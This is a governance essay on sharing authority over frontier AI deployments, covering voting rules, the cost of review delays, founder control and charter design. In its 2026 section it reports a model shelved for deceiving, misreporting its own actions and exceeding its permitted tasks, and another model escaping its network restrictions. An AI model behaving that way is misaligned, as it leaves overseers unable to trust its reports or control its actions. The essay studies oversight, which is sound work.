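Making every approver fully liable would discourage good candidates from serving and give those who did serve a reason to refuse almost everything. A better contract would cover the cost of honest mistakes but leave approvers liable for certifying tests they hadn't checked or hiding a result.

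### Giving each decision an owner

For each major deployment, the company should name one owner who prepares the proposal, vouches for its accuracy and must stop the deployment if agreed warning signs appear. The owner shouldn't vote on the proposal. She also needs to be senior enough to stop the deployment, or executives could use a junior employee as a scapegoat.

Approvers should vote by name and give their reasons before anyone knows the outcome. Delaware law already lets a director escape liability for an unlawful dividend by having her dissent entered in the minutes, while directors who wilfully or negligently approve it can each be liable for the full amount. Recorded votes also let a leader see who opposed him, so approvers need the same protection from dismissal as other independent members, and the company could delay publishing their names.

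A group's decision is harder to explain when the group votes on several questions at once. Suppose three approvers will support a release only if the tests are complete and the safeguards are strong. The first believes both. The second believes only that the tests are complete, and the third only that the safeguards are strong. A majority thinks each condition is met, yet the release loses by two votes to one. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The decision is easier to explain if one qualified person answers each factual question first and the group then votes on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

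Someone who took no part in the decision should review it later, even if nothing went wrong, and judge people by what they knew at the time. The review should be separate from any lawsuit. American law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on air crashes from trials for damages, so its investigators can look for causes without also settling who should pay.

Suppose a company wants to give 200 of its researchers a model that is very good at finding security flaws. The head of research is responsible for the proposal. An outside evaluator confirms that the company tested this version and disclosed all the results, and the head of security confirms that users can't copy the weights. Five approvers then consider the remaining risk, and four vote yes. The fifth votes no because the company plans to check the usage logs only once a week.

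In the fifth week, a researcher uses the model to break into another company's network. The break-in is discovered in the logs six days later, and the head of research waits two more days before suspending access. The reviewer finds that the evaluator and the head of security answered their questions correctly. The four who voted yes have to explain why they accepted weekly checks despite a colleague's warning. The head of research has to answer for the two-day delay, although she needed three other people's consent to launch the model.

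## What shared authority costs in speed and competitiveness

In that example, researchers couldn't use the new model until an evaluator, the head of security and five approvers had finished their work. A rival whose founder decides alone could have given its staff a similar model the same day. If such delays add up, the company that reviews its models launches later, earns less and has more trouble attracting researchers and investors. Money and talent then move to companies with fewer checks, and those companies build the most capable systems without the checks that were meant to make AI safer.

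Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that having the best model on the market for longer brings a clear economic advantage, but that more testing time makes researchers more confident a launch is safe. Anthropic also believes it has to train leading models itself to do good safety research on them. On that view, a careful company that falls behind loses influence over safety as well as sales. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman, concluded that self-regulation would not withstand the pressure of such large profits, so governments had to act.

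### How much of a lead a review uses up

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for nearly as long since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and the middle of 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. A two-week review would take up about 29% of a typical lead.

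That figure assumes the review starts only after all other work has finished. If a review takes d days, of which s run alongside testing, and the lead lasts L days, the share lost is

(d − s) / L.

If the approvers read test results as they arrive and need only four days after the last one, they use 4 of 49 days, or about 8%.

A company's lead also lasts longer than a model's. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 in March 2026, and seven weeks later its own GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3. Globaia, a dashboard that uses Epoch's data, shows the lead passing from one company to another only 12 times since March 2023. If that count runs to November 2026, companies' leads after GPT-4's have averaged about 12 weeks.

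The relevant rival may be even further behind. According to Epoch AI, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

| What the company could lose | Typical length | Share used by a two-week review |
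| --- | --- | --- |
| One model's lead | 7 weeks | 29% |
| One company's lead | About 12 weeks | About 17% |
| Closed models' lead over downloadable ones | 4 months | 12% |
| American models' lead over Chinese ones | 7 months | 7% |

Customers might not notice a two-week difference in capability. The highest capability score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so two weeks of progress is worth about half a point. That is much smaller than the margin of error, since GPT-5.5 Pro's score is somewhere between about 158 and 170. Still, a customer about to sign a long contract may choose from the models on sale that week.

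If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by a tenth, a two-week delay in approving it would cost the company roughly $125 million. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), or about $630 million a week. The company can keep selling its existing models during the review, so the estimate counts only the revenue the new model would add. The tenth is an assumption, and losing a large customer could cost more.

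Delays accumulate when reviews halt work on the next model. If that work continues, a company that waits two weeks before every public launch stays two weeks behind where it would otherwise be, however many models it launches. If each review halts the work, six reviews a year add up to a twelve-week delay. Reviews before internal deployment are more likely to halt it, because researchers may be waiting for the new model to help them build its successor. The company could reduce the delay by letting a small group use the model under close monitoring during the review, though the approvers would have to agree to that first.

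### What founder control has done for other companies

The worry is based on the assumption that founders who decide alone run more successful companies. Researchers have tested a similar claim by comparing dual-class companies with single-class ones.

*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) examined insiders' votes separately from their financial stake in American companies. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger stake, and less when insiders had more votes. The pattern was statistically weaker when the study tried to account for companies choosing their own share structure.

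Company age may explain part of the disagreement over whether founder control helps. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) matched 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies of similar size and profitability that had listed in the same industry within two years of them. It compared the two groups on Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. At the end of the listing year, the average was 3.20 for dual-class companies and 2.81 for the others, a premium of about 14%. The premium had disappeared by about five years after listing, and a discount appeared after seven to nine years.

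The early premium was concentrated in companies run by relatively young founders, which fits the idea that extra votes protect a founder with an unusual plan from impatient investors. The later discount was linked to a growing gap between insiders' votes and their financial stake. But Cremers and colleagues caution that the extra votes may not have caused the premium, because companies in high demand may be able to get both a high price and extra votes for their founders.

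Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, survey the newer research and find the evidence on company value inconclusive. They describe a study by Kim and Michaely of 920 dual-class companies, whose profit margins, productivity and innovation declined relative to other companies' as they aged. They also report that when Belgium's parliament abolished dual-class shares in 1934, share prices rose at companies that had adopted the structure late and fell slightly at those that had used it from the start.

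Extra votes may not keep chief executives in their jobs. A 2025 study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman compared 79 venture-backed dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. Excluding departures through a sale of the company, a chief executive's yearly chance of leaving was 7.0% at the dual-class companies and 7.6% at the others. The sample was small, and some chief executives at the dual-class companies had far fewer votes than Musk or Zuckerberg.

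None of this is strong evidence about frontier AI companies. Share prices measure a company's worth to investors, and a reckless launch could raise them while endangering people who own no shares. The studies also compare founders with ordinary shareholders, not with a safety committee or a trust, which would usually push for more caution.

The AI companies also have an unusually large gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity. In Cremers and colleagues' sample, the average gap grew from 15 to 23 percentage points over eight years, according to the survey. On the day Anthropic listed, its seven founders had 50.1% of the votes and about 10% of the equity, a gap of about 40 points, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Musk's gap at SpaceX is similar.

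The research supports putting a time limit on founder control. Cremers and colleagues favour a vote seven years after listing, in which the other shareholders would decide whether the founder keeps extra voting power. A designer concerned with safety might give that decision to a body with a safety mission instead.

### Who stopped what in 2026

Several companies slowed down in 2026 despite the competition. On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately report what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. It was also better at completing long tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up a model customers would probably have wanted.

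The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the decision, but the press accounts don't identify who made it. Such decisions normally fall to Altman, and none of the accounts mentions the foundation's Safety and Security Committee stepping in. OpenAI also had other products to sell, since it had launched two GPT-6 models the week before and said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

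OpenAI had also just halted training of its top models on tasks that use external tools, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The 11-day pause followed one model's escape from its network restrictions. Again, the company announced the decision without saying who made it.

Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He could have refused the delay, no matter who proposed it. He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

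Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Leads in this industry tend to be short, so it may seldom have such a lead. The promise was part of a voluntary policy, so Anthropic could change it without the consent of a regulator or a court.

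This is the best evidence for the worry, because a company founded to put safety first decided that it could not promise to stop while its rivals continued. But the promise it gave up was to pause for as long as necessary, which could have delayed it far longer than a two-week review would.

When Anthropic went public in November, Amodei said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He also said it would not bend to business or political pressure. That sounds stronger than the February policy, but a public statement gives the trust no new power to enforce it. The company's nearly $900 billion in computing commitments would make a long pause very expensive.

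Anthropic's unusual structure did not stop investors from buying its shares. The offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and the shares closed 17% higher on the first day. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) had pointed out that the trust's influence could lead the company to choose less profitable strategies. But investors may have expected the trust to intervene rarely, or cared mainly about the company's rapid growth. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the trust, or with one that could veto releases.

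The companies whose founders have the most control were not ahead either. In April 2026, Meta's Muse Spark scored 154.6 on Epoch's index and xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9, against 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro. At 14 points a year, those gaps are roughly six and eleven months. Meta's gap is within the margin of error, and both companies may have trailed for reasons unrelated to who makes decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic are also imperfect examples of shared authority, because their executives still make most decisions about releases. The scores therefore give reason to doubt that sole control guarantees a lead, but they don't show that checks have little effect on a company's speed or competitiveness.

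### Can one person stop faster?

Sole control can also be defended on safety grounds. A founder who sees an alarming test result can cancel a launch that afternoon, whereas a committee has to meet, read the evidence and agree, which it may fail to do if the evidence is ambiguous. Founders also have as much reason as anyone to avoid a catastrophe that would kill them.

Relying on individuals widens the range of outcomes. Some founders will be much more cautious than a committee and others much more reckless, and a cautious founder can't stop a rival's launch. Suppose five companies each have a caution score, and any company that scores below 6 will release something catastrophic. The scores are independent and normally distributed, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 under shared control or 4 under sole control. The chance that at least one company scores below 6 is then about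 11% under shared control and 58% under sole control.

These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that companies decide independently, which they would not if they copied one another. It also assumes that both arrangements produce the same average caution. People who found AI companies may be more optimistic about the technology than most, and if so, sole control would lower average caution as well as widen its range.

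A wider range of scores can help if the average is already low. If the average score were 5, the chance that all five companies were safe would be only about 0.3% under shared control and 1% under sole control. If one company were so far ahead that only its decision mattered, the chance that it was safe would be 31% under shared control and 40% under sole control. The case for sole control is therefore strongest in a dangerous world with one dominant company. The lead has changed often since 2024, which suggests that no company has been that far ahead.

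A company that shares authority can still stop quickly if it lets any one approver order a short pause. OpenAI and Meta showed in 2026 that companies can stop when the chief executive is willing, but a separate right to order a pause would let others stop the company when the chief executive is unwilling.

### Reducing the disadvantage

If every company has to wait two weeks, none loses its place to another by waiting. OpenAI's spokesperson favoured policies that cover the whole industry rather than one company, according to the Greek news site Reporter. Companies can use this position as an excuse for not acting first, but equal rules are the only remedy here that removes the advantage of having no checks. The rules would have to apply to companies regardless of their share structure, or founders would choose a structure the rules didn't cover.

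National rules would leave foreign rivals free to continue. Opponents of Trump's planned 90-day window for government testing made this argument about China. If the whole window were added delay, 90 days would use up about 42% of the average American lead, and the 30-day window he later adopted would use up 14%. The objection is therefore much stronger against long delays than short ones. But the average describes past models, and one theft of model weights could eliminate the lead.

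Fast tracks can reduce the delay without a new law. American drug regulators aim to decide on priority applications in about six months instead of ten. If an AI company allowed 30 days to review a new model but only seven to review a change to an existing one, a year with one new model and five changes would involve 65 days of reviews, instead of 180 if every review took 30 days. Managers would have a reason to label new models as changes to existing ones, so the approvers should choose the track.

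The company can also limit reviews to a few decisions, so that most product updates aren't delayed. It can avoid requiring unanimity, which would stop many safe deployments. The first internal use of a new model should still require review, even though waiting may slow research. The company should spend money to shorten that review, for instance by having evaluators and computing power ready before training ends.

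A company can adopt a short list and fast tracks on its own, and competition is a weak excuse for refusing a review that adds only a few days. But Anthropic's change of policy suggests that even a cautious company may not keep a promise to pause for several months unless its main rivals have to stop too.

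## Putting the parts together in one company

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because the promise was in a policy the company had written for itself. A rule that has to hold even if the founder changes their mind should be in a document the founder can't rewrite alone. American companies can use several kinds of document for this, which differ mainly in who must consent to a change.

### Which documents a founder can rewrite

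The table orders the instruments from easiest to hardest to change for a founder who holds most of the votes in a Delaware company and elects its board. The order in the middle is a judgement, because the strength of a contract depends on how willing the other party is to enforce it.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | What the founder would have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bylaws | A majority of shareholders' votes, and usually the board too | Vote |
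| Ordinary charter provision | The board proposes a change and a majority of votes approves it | Have his directors propose it, then vote |
| Contract with a government | The company and the officials then in office | Wait for it to expire, or bargain with the next administration |
| Shareholder agreement | The company and the shareholder who signed it | Buy that shareholder out, or break the agreement and go to court |
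| Special share class with its own veto | The holder of the class | Win over the holder, or whoever chooses the holder |
| Settlement with an attorney general | The company and the state | Persuade the attorney general or a successor |
| Statute | The legislature | Lobby, or leave the state if the law covers only companies incorporated there |

Bylaws are a poor place for rules meant to restrain a founder, although OpenAI reportedly keeps its threshold for dismissing the chief executive there. A charter is safer if someone other than the founder elects most of the directors, because shareholders can't amend it until the board proposes the change. A charter can also require more than a majority vote to amend it. At Meta, a two-thirds requirement would mean Zuckerberg needed almost 6% of the votes from other shareholders.

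A company can go further by creating a special share class in its charter whose holder elects particular directors. Delaware law gives the class a separate vote on amendments that would harm its special rights. The charter should expressly extend that vote to mergers, because otherwise a founder could merge the company into a new one whose charter omits the class. According to ailabwatch, an older version of Anthropic's charter kept the trust's share in existence until the trust chose to convert it, and the company couldn't disempower the trust before then.

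The weakness of this design is that it depends on who holds the share. Anthropic's prospectus discusses what would happen if the trust's share reached someone with no commitment to the company's mission. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit, but those provisions leave them a lot of discretion. A special class of shares can also give a group a say without giving it board seats. stol.it's *Anthropic plant vor Börsengang Gründerstimmenmehrheit* reported before the listing that Anthropic's employee shares were meant to carry the deciding vote on certain questions.

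#### Delaware's 2024 amendment

Shareholder agreements became more useful in 2024. A Delaware judge had struck down parts of an agreement between the investment bank Moelis & Company and its founder. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware General Assembly Approves 2024 Amendments to General Corporation Law* explains that the judge did so because the founder's consent rights left the board too little power to manage the business. The Delaware General Assembly responded by passing *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), which the governor signed on 17 July.

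Under the new rule, a company can promise a shareholder that it won't take a specified action, that it will get someone's consent first, or that it or a named body will act in a certain way, according to Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations*. The promise can be made to a current or prospective shareholder, and the board decides the minimum the shareholder must give in return, according to Pryor Cashman's *What's Next After 2024 Market Practice DGCL Amendments*. An outside trust could therefore buy one share and receive the right to veto named deployments, without waiting for shareholders to amend the charter.

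The agreement can't override the charter, so a founder with enough votes might try to amend the charter to defeat the agreement. The agreement should forbid this, and the company should copy the consent right into a special share as soon as it can. The charter should also authorize any ethics board that will make decisions for the directors, because a board can delegate its authority only as the charter permits (DarrowEverett, *How New Delaware Amendments Impact Stockholder, Merger Agreements*).

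Founders can use these arrangements too. A friendly board could sell a founder a veto over his own dismissal for a token sum. According to PierFerd's *Moelis and Its Aftermath*, the judge remarked that the bank's founder could have secured most of the same control through a charter amendment or a golden share. A charter that protects an outside trust should therefore bar the company from signing such agreements with anyone else unless the trust consents.

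#### The limits of public law

An attorney general needs leverage to get a company to settle. California and Delaware had leverage over OpenAI because it began as a nonprofit, but they have nothing comparable over Meta or SpaceX. Even a statute may not last. Delaware requires two thirds of the members of each house to amend its corporation law, yet the legislature amended it in 2024 less than six months after the ruling that prompted the change, and passed SB 21 in March 2025. One company would have a harder time getting a federal law rewritten, and couldn't avoid it by moving to Nevada.

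### An illustration with nine seats

The company in this example is invented. Its charter divides nine board seats among four groups:

- the founder and early investors elect three directors;
- employees elect two, with one vote each;
- an outside trust names two;
- minority shareholders, meaning those unconnected with the founder, must approve two and alone decide whether they stay.

Major deployments, including the first internal use of a more dangerous model, need six votes. Removing the chief executive takes five. Changing these rules takes seven, plus the consent of an outside body. That body should be separate from the trust, because otherwise a founder who gained control of the trust would control both its two votes and the required consent. In this example, the outside body is a nonprofit that holds a special share but no seats.

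| Decision | Votes needed | Extra votes the founder's three directors need | Directors needed to block it | Can the other six act alone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major deployment | 6 | 3 | 4 | Only if all six agree |
| Removing the chief executive | 5 | 2 | 5 | Yes, with one vote to spare |
| Changing the rules | 7, plus outside consent | 4 | 3 | No |

To get six of the nine votes, the founder must persuade directors from at least two other groups, since the founder has three directors and no other group has more than two. Of the 84 possible sets of six directors, 20 include all three of the founder's. The other three votes come from two groups in 12 of those sets and from all three other groups in the remaining eight.

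If every group votes as a bloc, any three groups can approve a deployment and any two can stop it, so the founder's additional seat makes no difference. That seat matters a great deal for changes to the rules, which need seven votes, because the other six directors can't pass a change without one of his directors.

The dismissal rule is the weakest of these. Suppose the chief executive can rely on the founder's three directors and has a 20% chance of having captured each of the other six independently. He has about a 10% chance of getting the three additional allies he needs for a dangerous deployment, but about a 34% chance of getting the two he needs to keep his job. If he instead captures the six in pairs, with a 20% chance for each pair, his chance of getting enough allies for the deployment hardly changes, but his chance of keeping his job rises to 49%.

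The company could exclude the founder's directors from votes on dismissal and require four of the other six to vote for it. He would then need three allies to keep his job, and his chance of having them would fall to about 10% in both cases. But any two groups could then dismiss him over an ordinary disagreement about strategy, so he would be less willing to accept the design.

The list of decisions also has a gap. Anything not on it needs only an ordinary majority of five, which the founder's directors can reach with one other group. Together they could cut the budget for outside evaluators. The list should therefore include the budgets and access rights of anyone who checks the company's models.

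### Four tests

#### A secret internal deployment

The chief executive gives a new model to twelve colleagues and doesn't tell the board. Nobody calls a vote, so the six-vote rule doesn't apply. A right to advance notice might not help either. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's trustees are entitled to notice of certain key actions by the board, but here the board has taken no action.

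The design provides no check on the model until the third week, when a staff-elected director hears about it from one of the twelve. Four directors could refuse permission for the model, but it is already running. Ordering a shutdown is an ordinary board decision, and it is slow because five of the other six directors have to agree if the founder's directors side with the chief executive.

Technical controls would help more than extra votes. The company's servers could block a new model from running at scale without a signed approval, and send an outside evaluator a log that executives can't edit. The evaluator would have to compare the log with the computing power in use, since executives might set up servers outside the system. The charter could also let any two directors from outside the founder's group order a 14-day halt. A second halt on the same model would require five votes.

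These changes would cost money, and faults in the approval system would sometimes delay harmless experiments. Two mistaken or hostile directors could also interrupt important research for two weeks. These drawbacks seem acceptable when the step under review could give a few people sole use of the company's best system.

#### Staff and founders united before a share sale

Employees expect to sell shares next month, at a price that depends on whether the company launches a new model. The founder's three directors and the two elected by staff all vote to launch. A launch needs six votes, so the trust's two directors and the minority's two can together block it.

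But all four have to hold out, and the minority's directors answer to people who would also gain from a higher share price. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable equity all pressed for Altman's return after OpenAI dismissed him in 2023. A similar alliance here would have seven board votes, enough to launch the model and to win a board vote to change the rules. Only the outside nonprofit could then stop it from weakening them permanently.

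Requiring at least one vote from a director the trust named would help, but raising the threshold for deployments to seven votes wouldn't, because the alliance already has seven. If this rule applied only in the six months before a planned share sale, the trust's two directors could jointly veto a launch then, and the founder would need to win over just one of them. The company could instead sell employees' shares on fixed dates and ban major launches in the 60 days before each sale. That would be simpler to enforce, but it would delay some safe products and leave staff less free to choose when they sell.

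Neither rule would stop the staff from threatening to leave if they lost the vote.

#### A government demand for exclusive access

Officials ask for sole use of a new model without its usual safeguards. A contract on those terms counts as a major deployment, so any four directors can refuse it even if the chief executive wants to sign, as the designers of the voting rule intended.

Refusing may be expensive, because officials could retaliate by discouraging other firms from dealing with the company. Even if the company sued and won, it could lose customers while it waited for the judgment. The two directors who answer to investors may give way first, and the founder's side would then need only one more vote.

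If the government classifies a request it makes to the company, directors without security clearance can't read what they are voting on. The company could arrange clearance in advance for at least one director from each group, and the charter could let any four directors hire lawyers to challenge a demand in the company's name. But the government decides who gets clearance, so it could exclude its critics, and the company might lose other public contracts if it sued.

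The design can't protect the company from a lawful order. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put national defence orders first, and it isn't clear whether he could use it to make an AI company remove safeguards. If he could, the directors could not block the order by voting. Congress would have to limit the power, for instance by requiring a judge's approval or a report to members of both parties.

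#### A rival's release and 48 hours to respond

If a competitor launches a better model on Monday and the chief executive wants permission to release an unfinished one by Wednesday, collecting the votes in time is feasible. Assuming each of the nine directors has a 10% chance of being unreachable, and silence counts as refusal, the six votes needed arrive in time about 99% of the time when all nine favour the release, 85% when seven do, and 53% when only six do. Deputies who could vote for absent directors would raise these chances.

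Assessing the evidence is much harder, because evaluators can't test a new model properly in two days. If waiting would only lose the company sales, the directors should wait. The decision is more difficult if criminals can use the rival's model to find security flaws that the company's unfinished model could help defenders repair. The directors must then either vote without adequate tests or make the defenders wait for the model.

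They could reduce this problem by approving a limited release in advance. For example, evaluators could run basic tests on every model as it nears completion, and the board could agree that, in an emergency of this kind, the company may give 50 named security teams access to the latest tested version for seven days, without letting them download the weights. If such an emergency occurred, the board would only need to confirm that it fit the description.

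The company would pay for tests and computing power for releases that might never happen. One of the trust's directors should also have to agree that the emergency is real.

### Introducing the design at an existing company

A founder who controls a company can lose that control under its own rules only if he agrees. He may agree more readily to a gradual transfer than to an immediate one. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a precedent at Anthropic, where the trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. Tying a step to a fundraising target is sensible because the founder has a reason to reach the target.

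The danger is that he stops halfway. The first step should therefore make the later ones hard to cancel, even though nobody has tested the full design yet. A company could proceed in this order over about two years:

1. The founder and the company sign a shareholder agreement with the outside nonprofit, which buys one share. It sets the dates of the other steps and requires the nonprofit's consent to any delay. Shareholders add the same right to the charter at their next meeting.
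2. An outside evaluator starts work, and the company installs the signed approvals and the log. The founder loses secrecy at this point, but no votes.
3. The trust names two directors, leaving the founder's side with seven of the nine seats. Six months later the minority shareholders get their two, which leaves it with five.
4. The six-vote rule takes effect for downloadable weights and for exemptions from access controls, then for all major deployments. The founder's side needs one more vote.
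5. Employees elect the last two directors. The founder's side drops to three seats, and the rules on dismissal and on changing the charter take full effect.

The staff election comes late because the company needs time to decide who may vote and to find an outside organisation to run the ballot. The founder keeps an ordinary majority until then, which makes the early steps easier to accept but leaves him able to do a lot of harm. If the company expects a much more capable model within the two years, it should bring the six-vote rule forward.

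The order would need adjusting at Anthropic, because the trust has four of seven seats and would drop to two of nine. It would be better to keep those seats and add the main feature of the six-vote rule, a list of deployments that need consent from more than one group.

### What might persuade the founder

The best time to ask founders for concessions is when they need other people's votes. In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the shares that now give its founders 50.1% of the general vote, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*. Shareholders could have approved the shares on the condition that dangerous deployments require the trust's consent. Now anyone who wants that requirement has to persuade a majority of the seven founders, and some of the founders' decisions need more than a majority, according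 to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Similarly, the investors who sued over Meta's proposed non-voting shares could ask for limits on Zuckerberg's control as part of a settlement.

Public investors probably won't insist on such terms when a company lists. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Investors who have profited from founder control have little reason to reject it, whatever its effect on safety.

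A founder may care more about who comes after him. Anthropic's founders have accepted some restrictions on their successors. KSL reports that once their special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, a structure companies have used to slow hostile takeovers. A founder might also accept the nine-seat board if it took effect when he left or after seven years, whichever came first. But AI companies may build their most dangerous systems before then, so this arrangement is a poor bargain unless the six-vote rule starts immediately.

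The design also gives him some protection. He keeps his shares and the money they earn, and nobody can change the rules without at least one of his three directors. The votes that restrain him would also restrain a president or large investor who tried to take over the company. He can point to the arrangement when governments and large customers ask who could stop him from misusing the company's models. Ignoring outsiders may also be risky. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had tried to raise them. Nobody can know whether a different board would have acted sooner.

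A founder may still refuse for fear of losing to a less restricted rival. He could sign an agreement that takes effect only when two named competitors accept similar rules, so that he wouldn't be restricted before they were. Each founder might then wait for the others, so a government could set a deadline and offer its largest AI contracts only to companies that had signed. A founder who doesn't need those contracts, or anyone else's votes or money, has little reason to agree, and a statute would be needed to compel him.
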